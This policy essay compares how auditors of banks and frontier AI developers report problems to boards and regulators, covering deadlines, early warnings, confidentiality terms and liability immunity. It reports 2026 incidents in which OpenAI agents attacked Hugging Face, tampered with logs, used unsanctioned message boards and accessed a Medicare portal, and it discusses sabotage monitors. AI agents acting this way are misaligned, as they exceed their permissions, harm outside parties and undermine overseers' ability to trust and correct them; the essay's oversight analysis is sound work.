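Bank auditors have reported directly to supervisors for decades. In Britain the duty to report grew out of the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), an international bank that hid enormous losses through fraud. The Banking Act 1987 had allowed auditors to share information about a bank with the Bank of England, its supervisor at the time, but had not required them to. By the spring of 1990, BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, had warned that some transactions appeared false or deceitful. The Bank of England knew of the warning but hoped that BCCI's main shareholders in Abu Dhabi would rescue it. In March 1991 it commissioned Price Waterhouse to investigate formally, and in July, after reading the results, it joined regulators in other countries in closing BCCI.

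Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry recommended in 1992 that Parliament turn the auditors' permission to report into a duty, and the government did so in 1994. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. Under the current EU directive on banks, an auditor must promptly report anything likely to be a material breach of the law, threaten the bank's continued functioning, or lead the auditor to refuse to certify the accounts or express reservations about them. The auditor must also tell the bank's management body at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to. An AI law could adopt this rule almost word for word. It keeps the directors informed, but lets the auditor report without telling them if they are involved in the problem.

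In Switzerland, auditors who check a bank's compliance with supervisory law send their report to the regulator, FINMA, and a copy to the bank's board. If they find an ordinary violation, they give the bank a deadline to correct it and inform FINMA only if the bank misses the deadline. They must report serious violations at once. This arrangement would suit AI audits, because a developer could complete an overdue test without involving the regulator, while the auditor would have to report immediately if a filter for dangerous biological content had failed. However, Swiss banks have traditionally chosen and paid these auditors, which the International Monetary Fund has criticised as a conflict of interest.

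The duty to report works only if auditors use it. British bank auditors had this duty throughout the period before the financial crisis, but a House of Lords committee reported in 2011 that they and supervisors had held very few meetings, which it called a "dereliction of duty" by both. Many of the bad decisions behind the crisis were legal, so an auditor waiting for a clear breach might never have contacted the supervisor. Regular meetings give auditors a chance to raise concerns that don't yet justify a formal report. An AI regulator should schedule them from the start, with a board representative present for part of the time.

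### Would developers tell auditors less?

The main objection to having auditors report directly to the regulator is that a developer's staff will stop confiding in an auditor who may pass on what they say. An engineer who finds that a filter fails easily might not write it down. Managers might answer only the exact question asked and bring a lawyer to each interview. The regulator would then receive more reports, but they would be based on less information.

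Banking offers only indirect evidence on whether a duty to report to the regulator makes people less candid with auditors, because nobody can observe what a banker would have told an auditor who had no such duty. British banks have given auditors access to their books under this duty for more than thirty years. But a bank needs audited accounts to stay in business, so the auditors' continued access doesn't show that bankers still volunteer their doubts.

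Known failures provide a better test, and they suggest that clients with something serious to hide will hide it whatever the rule. BCCI deceived its auditors when they were allowed but not required to report. London Capital & Finance, a British investment firm that collapsed in 2019, misled its auditor, PwC, when reporting was required. During the audit of its 2016 accounts, the firm gave PwC inaccurate information, and a senior figure there behaved aggressively towards the audit team. PwC suspected fraud but did not tell the FCA, which fined it £15 million in 2024. The firm's lack of candour was one reason for PwC's suspicion, so in this case it should have prompted a report.

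Two cases cannot show how honest companies behave, and the objection is most serious for those companies. An honest developer with an embarrassing but fixable weakness might well discuss it more openly if the conversation stayed private. The Swiss approach reduces this problem by allowing time to correct ordinary violations. Staff can speak freely about most faults if they know in advance that the auditor will report only an inadequate safeguard, a false statement, interference with the audit or an imminent danger to the regulator.

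The objection also depends on whether the auditor has a legal right to information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused an IVO access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, so it could not easily retaliate by withholding information. Illinois also gives its auditors a right to the materials they need, though it sets no separate penalty for withholding them. An evaluator that tests models by invitation has no such right. If it promised to report every serious finding to the state, a developer could stop inviting it, and the public might lose the only outside check on that developer's models.

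Developers should therefore expect auditors with legally guaranteed access to report directly to the regulator. Voluntary evaluators could promise to report only imminent catastrophic risk, which would preserve most of the benefit and give developers less reason to exclude them. A developer that still refused to work with such an evaluator would be hard to trust.

### Can the receiving agencies act?

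In Illinois, the main recipient of these reports is an emergency-management agency. It also oversees radiation safety, so it has some experience of technical hazards, but it needs people who understand frontier models to understand an audit of a frontier developer. The law provides money for this by making large developers share the cost of administering it, but it gives the agency little power. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can enforce the law's safety obligations, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law gives neither office the power to stop a release. It requires both to review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't require anyone to read an audit report.

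Even modest oversight of auditors is expensive. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the auditor programme in an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which covered enrolling auditors and receiving complaints about them (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). An agency that also had to judge auditors' findings on biological weapons or model theft would need specialists whom AI companies pay very well.

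Commerce would face the hardest task. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, set up a licensing system for IVOs, define which changes to a model or framework are significant, and open secure channels for reports. The developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund the rest. If five developers were subject to every requirement, Commerce would receive at least ten IVO assessments, five compliance audits and twenty summaries of internal risks each year, not counting supplemental reports or the developers' replies. A team of a few dozen people could read those 35 documents, but it would have much more difficulty confirming an IVO's warning about a new model within days and then defending an emergency order at a hearing.

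The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. It can have a general-purpose model withdrawn and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research, industrial policy and many other parts of the AI Act.

An agency can compensate for a small staff by preparing before the first warning arrives. It can keep outside specialists under contract, agree with each developer on secure access to its models, and practice issuing an emergency order in an invented case. BCCI's supervisor had a credible warning more than a year before it closed the bank, so officials also need a reason not to delay a decision. A simple one would be a duty to answer every referral in writing, explain any decision not to act, and send a confidential copy to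 the legislature.

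## How fast each notice should be given

Existing rules give auditors anywhere from a few hours to several months to warn officials. How soon a warning arrives also depends on which event starts the deadline period. A law that allows three days from the auditor's final conclusion may produce a later warning than one that allows four weeks from the auditor's first suspicion.

### Deadlines in existing rules and bills

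Section 10A (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) sets fixed deadlines only for the last steps, after the auditor has reported to the full board. The Illinois General Assembly set a deadline for the developer but not for the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets deadlines for both. The last row of the table covers developers that have signed the EU's code of practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives developers' staff a summary of the code's deadlines.

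| Who must report | To whom | What starts the clock | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor, Section 10A | Management and the audit committee | The auditor learns of a possible illegal act | As soon as practicable |
| Listed company, Section 10A | SEC | The board receives the auditor's formal report | 1 business day |
| Financial auditor, Section 10A | SEC | The company's day ends and the auditor has no copy of its notice | 1 more business day |
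| AI auditor, SB 315 | Developer | Nothing | No limit |
| Developer, SB 315 | Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | The developer receives the audit report | 30 days |
| Developer, SB 315 | The same two offices | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Developer, FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary | The developer receives the compliance audit report | 30 days |
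| IVO, FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary and developer | The IVO determines that an earlier conclusion or statement no longer holds | 7 days |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The IVO determines that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as practicable, at most 72 hours |
| US food certifier | FDA, then the facility | The certifier discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious danger | Immediately |
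| MDSAP auditor | Participating regulators | An audit produces a finding that requires early notice | 5 working days |
| Australian company auditor, section 311 | ASIC | The auditor becomes aware of grounds to suspect a significant breach, or of interference with the audit | As soon as practicable, at most 28 days |
| Developer, EU code | AI Office | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

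Australia has the longest outer limit for an auditor's own notice, at 28 days, but that period starts when the auditor forms a suspicion. An IVO's 72 hours start only when it makes a determination, which it can postpone. If an IVO made that determination a month after its first reasonable suspicion, shortening the limit to 24 hours would bring the notice forward by only two days, whereas starting the 72 hours at the suspicion would bring it forward by a month.

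A short limit set in business days can also be longer than it looks. If a board receives a Section 10A report on a Friday, the company has until Monday to notify the SEC and the auditor has until Tuesday. A public holiday on Monday adds another day. This hardly matters for a set of accounts, but an AI model keeps running over the weekend, so limits for dangerous findings should be set in hours.

The food rule requires the certifier to give notice "immediately", with no grace period, but the FDA might struggle to prove that a notice sent after two days was late. AI rules should copy the FRONTIER Act and Australian law, which avoid this problem by combining a general duty with an outer limit. An IVO that confirms a danger in an hour cannot simply wait until the seventy-first hour to report it, and one that works slowly still has a deadline.

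Trahan's revision may change the FRONTIER Act's figures. She published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but ten days later the full text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### A missing safeguard under three rules

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that a monitoring system will check everything its coding model does for signs of sabotage. On Monday, day 0, the external auditor finds and confirms that nobody has switched the monitor on for a version that only the company's own engineers use. The auditor's annual report will reach the developer on day 60.

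Under SB 315, the missing monitor is a departure from the framework, which must cover risks from internal use. The auditor puts it in the annual report. The developer then has 30 days to send the state a redacted copy, so the state learns of the departure by day 90. If the auditor took until day 150 to finish, the state might not learn of it until day 180. No provision requires anyone to tell the board.

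The state could learn sooner from the developer, which must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another agreed schedule. But they cover only assessments the developer has made, and the auditor's discovery doesn't oblige the developer to make a new one. The directors might also hear from an engineer before they hear from the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to let safety staff report certain dangers and violations anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

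Under the FRONTIER Act, the date depends on whether the IVO has assessed this developer before. After each assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a reply with its framework attached. If the framework claims the monitor is running, that claim is arguably a statement in the reply, and the IVO must tell the Under Secretary and the developer by day 7 that it is untrue. The developer must give the IVO its plan for fixing the problem by day 14, the IVO must judge the plan by day 21, and the developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary by day 28.

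If the IVO determined on day 0 that the missing monitor created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce by day 3. But the seven-day rule does not apply to a first assessment, so a less urgent finding could wait for the first regular report, up to six months away. A developer too small to need an IVO would have only a compliance auditor, and the Under Secretary would learn about the missing monitor by day 90, as in Illinois.

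Under a Section 10A-style rule for AI, the auditor would assess whether the deviation from the framework was material, instead of whether an illegal act affected the accounts. The rule has no fixed deadline for the early steps, so we assume that the auditor tells management and the board committee within two days and gives them until day 14 to act. If they do nothing, the auditor reports to the full board on day 14, a Monday. The company must then notify the regulator by day 15. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by day 16. If the company switches the monitor on during the first two weeks, the regulator never learns of the deviation.

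| Rule | When the board learns | When the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | No required date | By day 90 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO with an earlier assessment | No required date | By day 7 |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent catastrophic risk | No required date | By day 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO's first assessment | No required date | Up to six months after the work begins |
| Section 10A-style rule | Committee by day 2, full board on day 14 | Day 15 or 16, or never if the company acts in time |

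Only the Section 10A-style rule guarantees that the directors learn of the finding, but its exception for prompt repairs fits this case poorly. Switching on the monitor may take an engineer an hour, but it does not reveal what the model did while the monitor was off, which somebody would have to work out from old logs. The published framework was also untrue, so the regulator has a reason to hear about it even if the monitor is running again within hours. A better rule would combine the two-day notice to the committee from the Section 10A example with the seven-day notice to the regulator from the FRONTIER Act.

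### How long the auditor should keep checking

The auditor in the example confirmed its finding in a day. Many findings take longer, and each day of checking makes a false alarm less likely but leaves any real danger in place longer. The simple model below illustrates this tradeoff, and all its values are invented.

- p is the chance that the finding is right.
- r is the daily chance of serious harm if the finding is right.
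- L is the loss if the harm occurs.
- d is the number of days that further checking would take.
- q is the share of false alarms that the checking would catch.
- C is the cost of a false alarm.

Waiting costs p × r × L × d on average, because a real danger continues for d more days. Reporting at once costs (1 − p) × q × C on average, because some of the reports will be false alarms that checking would have prevented. The auditor should therefore report now when

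p × r × L × d > (1 − p) × q × C.

Suppose an auditor thinks a finding has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 each day. Two more weeks of checking would catch 80 per cent of false alarms, and each false alarm costs $1 million. The expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 0.0001 × $1 billion × 14, or $700,000. The expected cost of reporting at once is 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $400,000, so the auditor should report now.

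In this example, each day of waiting costs $50,000, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than eight days. This limit falls sharply as the auditor becomes more confident in the finding. If the finding has a 10 per cent chance of being right, checking is worthwhile for up to 72 days. At 90 per cent, the auditor should report within a day.

The daily chance of harm matters just as much and is much harder to estimate. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the eight days would shrink to about 19 hours, and even the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would be too long. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so legislators cannot calculate a deadline from the formula, but it does show that the most dangerous findings need a separate, much shorter one.

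The model also allows only a full check or none, although the first few days of checking usually resolve the most doubt. Suppose three days would catch 60 per cent of false alarms and another eleven days would catch a further 20 per cent. The first three days cost $150,000 in added danger and save $300,000 in false alarms. The next eleven cost $550,000 and save $100,000, so the auditor should check for three days and then report.

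The calculation assumes that a report ends the danger at once. If officials could prevent the harm only half the time, waiting would cause half as much harm on average, and the eight days would become sixteen. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking and the damage to the auditor's credibility from several false alarms in a row.

More importantly, the model does not distinguish between telling the developer and telling the regulator. If the auditor tells the developer on day 0 and the developer switches the monitor on, the daily chance of harm falls and the auditor has more time to check before it writes to the regulator. This is a good reason to tell the developer quickly, but a weaker reason to delay telling the regulator, because the developer may not act. The developer also bears most of the harm from a false alarm, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.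 A fixed time limit protects the public because an auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract will be tempted to give full weight to the developer's losses and hardly any to the public's.

### How quickly OpenAI noticed and reported two incidents

Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, show how long a developer can take to notice a problem before any reporting deadline begins. No auditor was responsible for reporting either incident, so they show OpenAI's speed rather than an auditor's.

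From 11 to 13 July, a group of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August.

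OpenAI took much longer to report the second incident. On 18 June, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on when in August it learned, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to report it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
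|---|---|---|
| From the start of the incident to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to the first disclosure or report | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 10 days | 84 days |

A 72-hour limit would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI disclosed its role within a day. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed that limit no matter when it discovered the access, and it would have met California's 15-day limit only if it had discovered the access on 26 August or later. Even if OpenAI had reported the access within an hour of discovering it, the report would have come at least 44 days after the event. Most of the delay in the Hugging Face case, and probably in the Medicare case, came before any reporting period could begin.

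These comparisons also assume that a deadline applied. California and Illinois count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported such harm from either event. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it might cover both events.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

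An auditor could help most by checking how quickly a developer notices such events. Illinois auditors must assess internal controls, and Latham & Watkins list written escalation procedures for critical safety incidents as a control developers might adopt. An auditor should test the procedure as well as read it. It could arrange for a test agent to make a harmless unauthorised connection, then time how long the warning takes to reach the responsible officer. If this took six weeks, the auditor would have a serious finding before any real incident occurred.

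The reports on Hugging Face also give a rough idea of how fast outsiders can work. METR and Redwood published theirs 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. They were investigating a known event with OpenAI's cooperation. They had no legal deadline, so an auditor with an urgent finding might work faster. But an auditor required to give a complete account within 72 hours would probably produce a poor one.

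### An early warning followed by a full report

An auditor can report both quickly and accurately by sending a short warning while it is still checking, then a full report when it has finished. OpenAI followed this pattern after the Hugging Face attack, although no law required it to, issuing a brief disclosure on 21 July and a detailed report 36 days later.

Food certifiers already do something similar. They follow their immediate notice with a regulatory audit report, due within 45 days after the audit ends. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in important industries, splits reporting into more stages. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report within a month after that notification.

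The EU's AI code also uses stages. According to Kodama and Chen, the initial report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer must then send an interim report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report on the causes and any corrective measures is due within 60 days of the resolution. Auditors could adopt the interim reports unchanged, since these would keep a serious finding from being forgotten between the first warning and the next annual audit.

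American AI laws contain only small parts of this approach. In Illinois, a developer that learns more after reporting an incident may send an amended report, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. Neither provides for a formal early warning from the auditor. Section 10A at least allows the first report to be oral. An auditor that has reported to the board orally can send the SEC the documentation of what it said. An AI auditor should likewise be able to telephone the regulator first and confirm the call in writing.

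The delay model helps explain why an early warning is worth sending. Suppose a mistaken confidential note to a few officials costs $100,000, while a mistaken full report costs $1 million because it leads to meetings, lawyers and a postponed release. With the other figures unchanged, the auditor should send the note within about 19 hours instead of eight days. It can then take the time it needs for the full report. The lower cost depends on the officials treating the note as a warning. If they ordered a halt after every note, a false warning would cost as much as a false report.

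Early warnings have two drawbacks. The first account of a problem is often wrong, and officials may remember it better than the correction. A cautious auditor might also send vague warnings about everything to avoid being accused later of staying silent. A cybersecurity agency that oversees thousands of companies could receive more of these than it could handle, but an AI regulator would deal with far fewer auditors. If the auditors of five developers each sent four warnings a year, officials would receive 20, or fewer than two a month.

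The auditor could also treat the warning as the end of its duty and delay the full report. The deadline for that report should therefore run from the date of the warning, not from a later determination. This is one of the strongest arguments for two stages, because an auditor that has sent a dated warning cannot extend the deadline by saying it is still undecided.

The warning should have a time limit that starts when the auditor has a reasonable suspicion. For an imminent catastrophic risk, 24 hours would be reasonable, and the auditor should notify the developer at the same time. For an inadequate safeguard or a false statement, the auditor could have 72 hours to warn the board committee and seven days to warn the regulator. A full report should follow within 14 days of the first warning, even if some questions remain open. These figures are judgements, and there is little direct evidence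 on how well such limits work for auditors. A regulator should review them after the first year.

In the example of the missing monitor, the auditor could give a useful warning in a few sentences. The auditor would name the model, state that the monitor is off, and say whether it saw this itself or heard it from an employee. It would also say what it has not yet checked, such as how long the monitor has been off and what the model did in that time. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the auditor should send a written withdrawal to everyone who received the warning.

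Any of these limits can be too long when a model is about to be released. The EU code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before its release, according to Kodama and Chen. If an evaluator with twenty days finds a serious weakness on the eighteenth and takes a week to report it, the public will already have the model. The auditor should therefore send its warning within the normal limit or before the release, whichever comes first.

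The regulator also needs a deadline for replying. NIS2 requires the authority to respond to an early warning with initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible. An AI regulator could use such a reply to tell the auditor which facts it needs most urgently, so that the auditor can check those first.

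## Confidentiality, legal protection and dependence on the developer

Confidentiality clauses can stop an auditor from warning officials. They do the most harm where no law requires a report, because a contract cannot normally cancel a statutory duty. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI still work without such a law. Their freedom to warn a board, a government or the public depends on what the developer agreed to and on how much they could lose by offending it.

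### What a developer can keep out of a report

A non-disclosure agreement forbids an evaluator from sharing what it learns. The developer often also has the right to review the evaluator's draft report, and what gets published depends on the terms of that review. Suppose an evaluator finds that users can get past a model's filter for dangerous biology requests by splitting a request into parts. If the developer may only correct errors, the finding stays in the report. If it may remove sensitive passages, it can delete the description of the method, which is sensible because readers could copy it. If it may refuse publication, it can prevent anyone else from learning that the filter is weak.

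Trade secrets cause harder disputes. The Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings, who said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, details of how a company rewarded a model during training might explain why the model cheats, but they might also help a competitor.

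Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes two security incidents at METR that year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even among its own staff (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

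The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the confidentiality terms a developer imposes on an IVO to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no such limit on the terms for a compliance auditor. The bill would also let the developer redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public version of an IVO's report, but only where reasonably necessary. Because every safeguard is a risk-prevention mechanism, a developer could try to use this provision to hide most criticism of its safeguards.

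### Terms that evaluators have disclosed

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR conducted its first pilots with developers under non-disclosure agreements, which gave it neither a right nor a duty to disclose its findings outside the companies.

METR's more recent reviews include some information about what is not public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report that contained five passages missing from the public one, and it tried to mark each conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

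Apollo Research has published its terms for an assessment inside OpenAI that the two organisations agreed in November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

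Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it would restrict findings about management most. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

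The UK AI Security Institute said in a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations that it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, so the public may never learn of some problems it finds. It also cannot order a developer to fix them.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agreement with OpenAI covered only the subjects in that title. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation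 and planned repairs were good enough. The investigators could not pursue the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

METR had recently called for broader investigations that would trace serious incidents back to the training and deployment conditions that produced the agents' motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August agreement left out the origin of those motives and any verdict on the company's conduct.

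Two METR employees and one Redwood employee worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). A reader in LessWrong's discussion of the investigation noted that they had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

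noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The report opens with an assurance that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to the conclusions. This assurance is valuable because METR would damage its own reputation if it were false. But it covers only deletions, and says nothing about evidence that OpenAI never supplied. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

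The report made public that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and that some had tried to tamper with logs, findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent, on the grounds that OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR again. The report's narrow scope is a more serious weakness, since completely honest investigators could still have had nothing to say about OpenAI's managers.

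### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, who works for the regulator and can tell it anything, an embedded evaluator has only the rights in its agreement.

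Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Faculty would not meet this condition because of Accenture's joint group with Anthropic.

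METR's appointment followed on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and can access most of the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic reports that the six cannot share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

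| Evaluator and developer | Subject of the work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No approval needed; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited than METR's |
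| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions and the rule on staff conversations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish what it learns, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

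METR, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are brief pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which may be true because the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor.

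At Anthropic, METR can warn the public without permission, but its route to the board is less certain. Under the accord, a board committee should receive the outside evaluator's reports, but the evaluator has no right to approach the committee directly. The terms Reuters describes do not mention governments. METR could therefore warn the public of a danger while officials lack the redacted details they need to act on it. Anthropic could solve this by letting METR send the unredacted text to a named government office whenever it publishes a redacted version.

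### Access as a form of payment

METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and tokens, the units in which they bill model use. METR estimated that OpenAI's contribution to the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000 at its usual prices. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need that help to survive. It still depends on developers for access to their unreleased models, which donors cannot provide.

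*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, which leaves evaluators to bargain over what it means.

Employees who supply evidence to evaluators are vulnerable too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. An evaluator's contract should therefore list the subjects staff may discuss freely and forbid the developer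 from punishing them for truthful answers. It should also guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed period, such as two years, whatever the evaluator finds.

### Protection from lawsuits

A developer could sue an auditor for revealing a trade secret or for a false alarm that delayed a profitable release. Even if the auditor won, the lawsuit could be very expensive. Older laws for financial auditors address this risk directly, whereas the FRONTIER Act mostly protects IVOs from a different kind of claim.

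Section 10A bars private lawsuits over the auditor's report to the SEC, without requiring the auditor to show good faith. But the protection covers only that report, so an auditor that telephones the SEC before the statutory conditions are met cannot rely on it.

British law protects more kinds of warning but sets stricter conditions. Under section 342 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an auditor breaches no duty merely by giving a financial regulator information or an opinion about a firm it audits, whether or not the regulator asked for it. The auditor must act in good faith and reasonably believe that the information or opinion is relevant to the regulator's work. This protection suits early warnings about AI, because an auditor could share a reasonable suspicion that later proved wrong. It does not cover statements to the public.

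The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO better if it missed a danger than if it warned of one that turned out not to exist. The IVO would be immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materialises, so victims of an attack it should have foreseen could not normally sue it. If the IVO instead raised a false alarm that cost the developer $200 million, the immunity would not apply because no catastrophe would have occurred. The IVO could argue that the bill required its report, but that defence would be weaker for a voluntary referral to the Attorney General. The bill gives compliance auditors no immunity.

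The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a company that lost $1 billion of property could not use it. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Recklessness is not enough under that definition. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of all this, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that followed the bill and the regulations would not be liable, whatever harm resulted.

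### Does immunity make auditors careless?

Liability normally gives professionals a reason to be careful, and the bill would remove most of that liability for IVOs. This may have only a limited effect, because an IVO can't lose more than it has. Suppose extra tests cost $1 million and cut the chance of missing a flaw that causes a $1 billion catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The tests would save the public $5 million on average. But if the IVO has $71 million, as much as METR raised in commitments, they would reduce its own expected losses by only $355,000, so even without the immunity, fear of lawsuits would not persuade it to pay for them.

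Full liability might also drive out the few organisations able to do the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. This risk is the best argument for some protection, but addressing it does not require near-total immunity. Congress could cap liability for careless assessments and require IVOs to carry insurance up to the cap. Under German law, the auditor of a listed company owes its client at most €16 million for ordinary negligence.

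If the cap in the example were $500 million, the tests would reduce the expected losses of the IVO and its insurer by $2.5 million, so the insurer would have good reason to insist on them. But insurers know very little about catastrophic AI risks and might refuse to offer such cover at an affordable price. Congress could start with a lower cap and raise it as a market develops.

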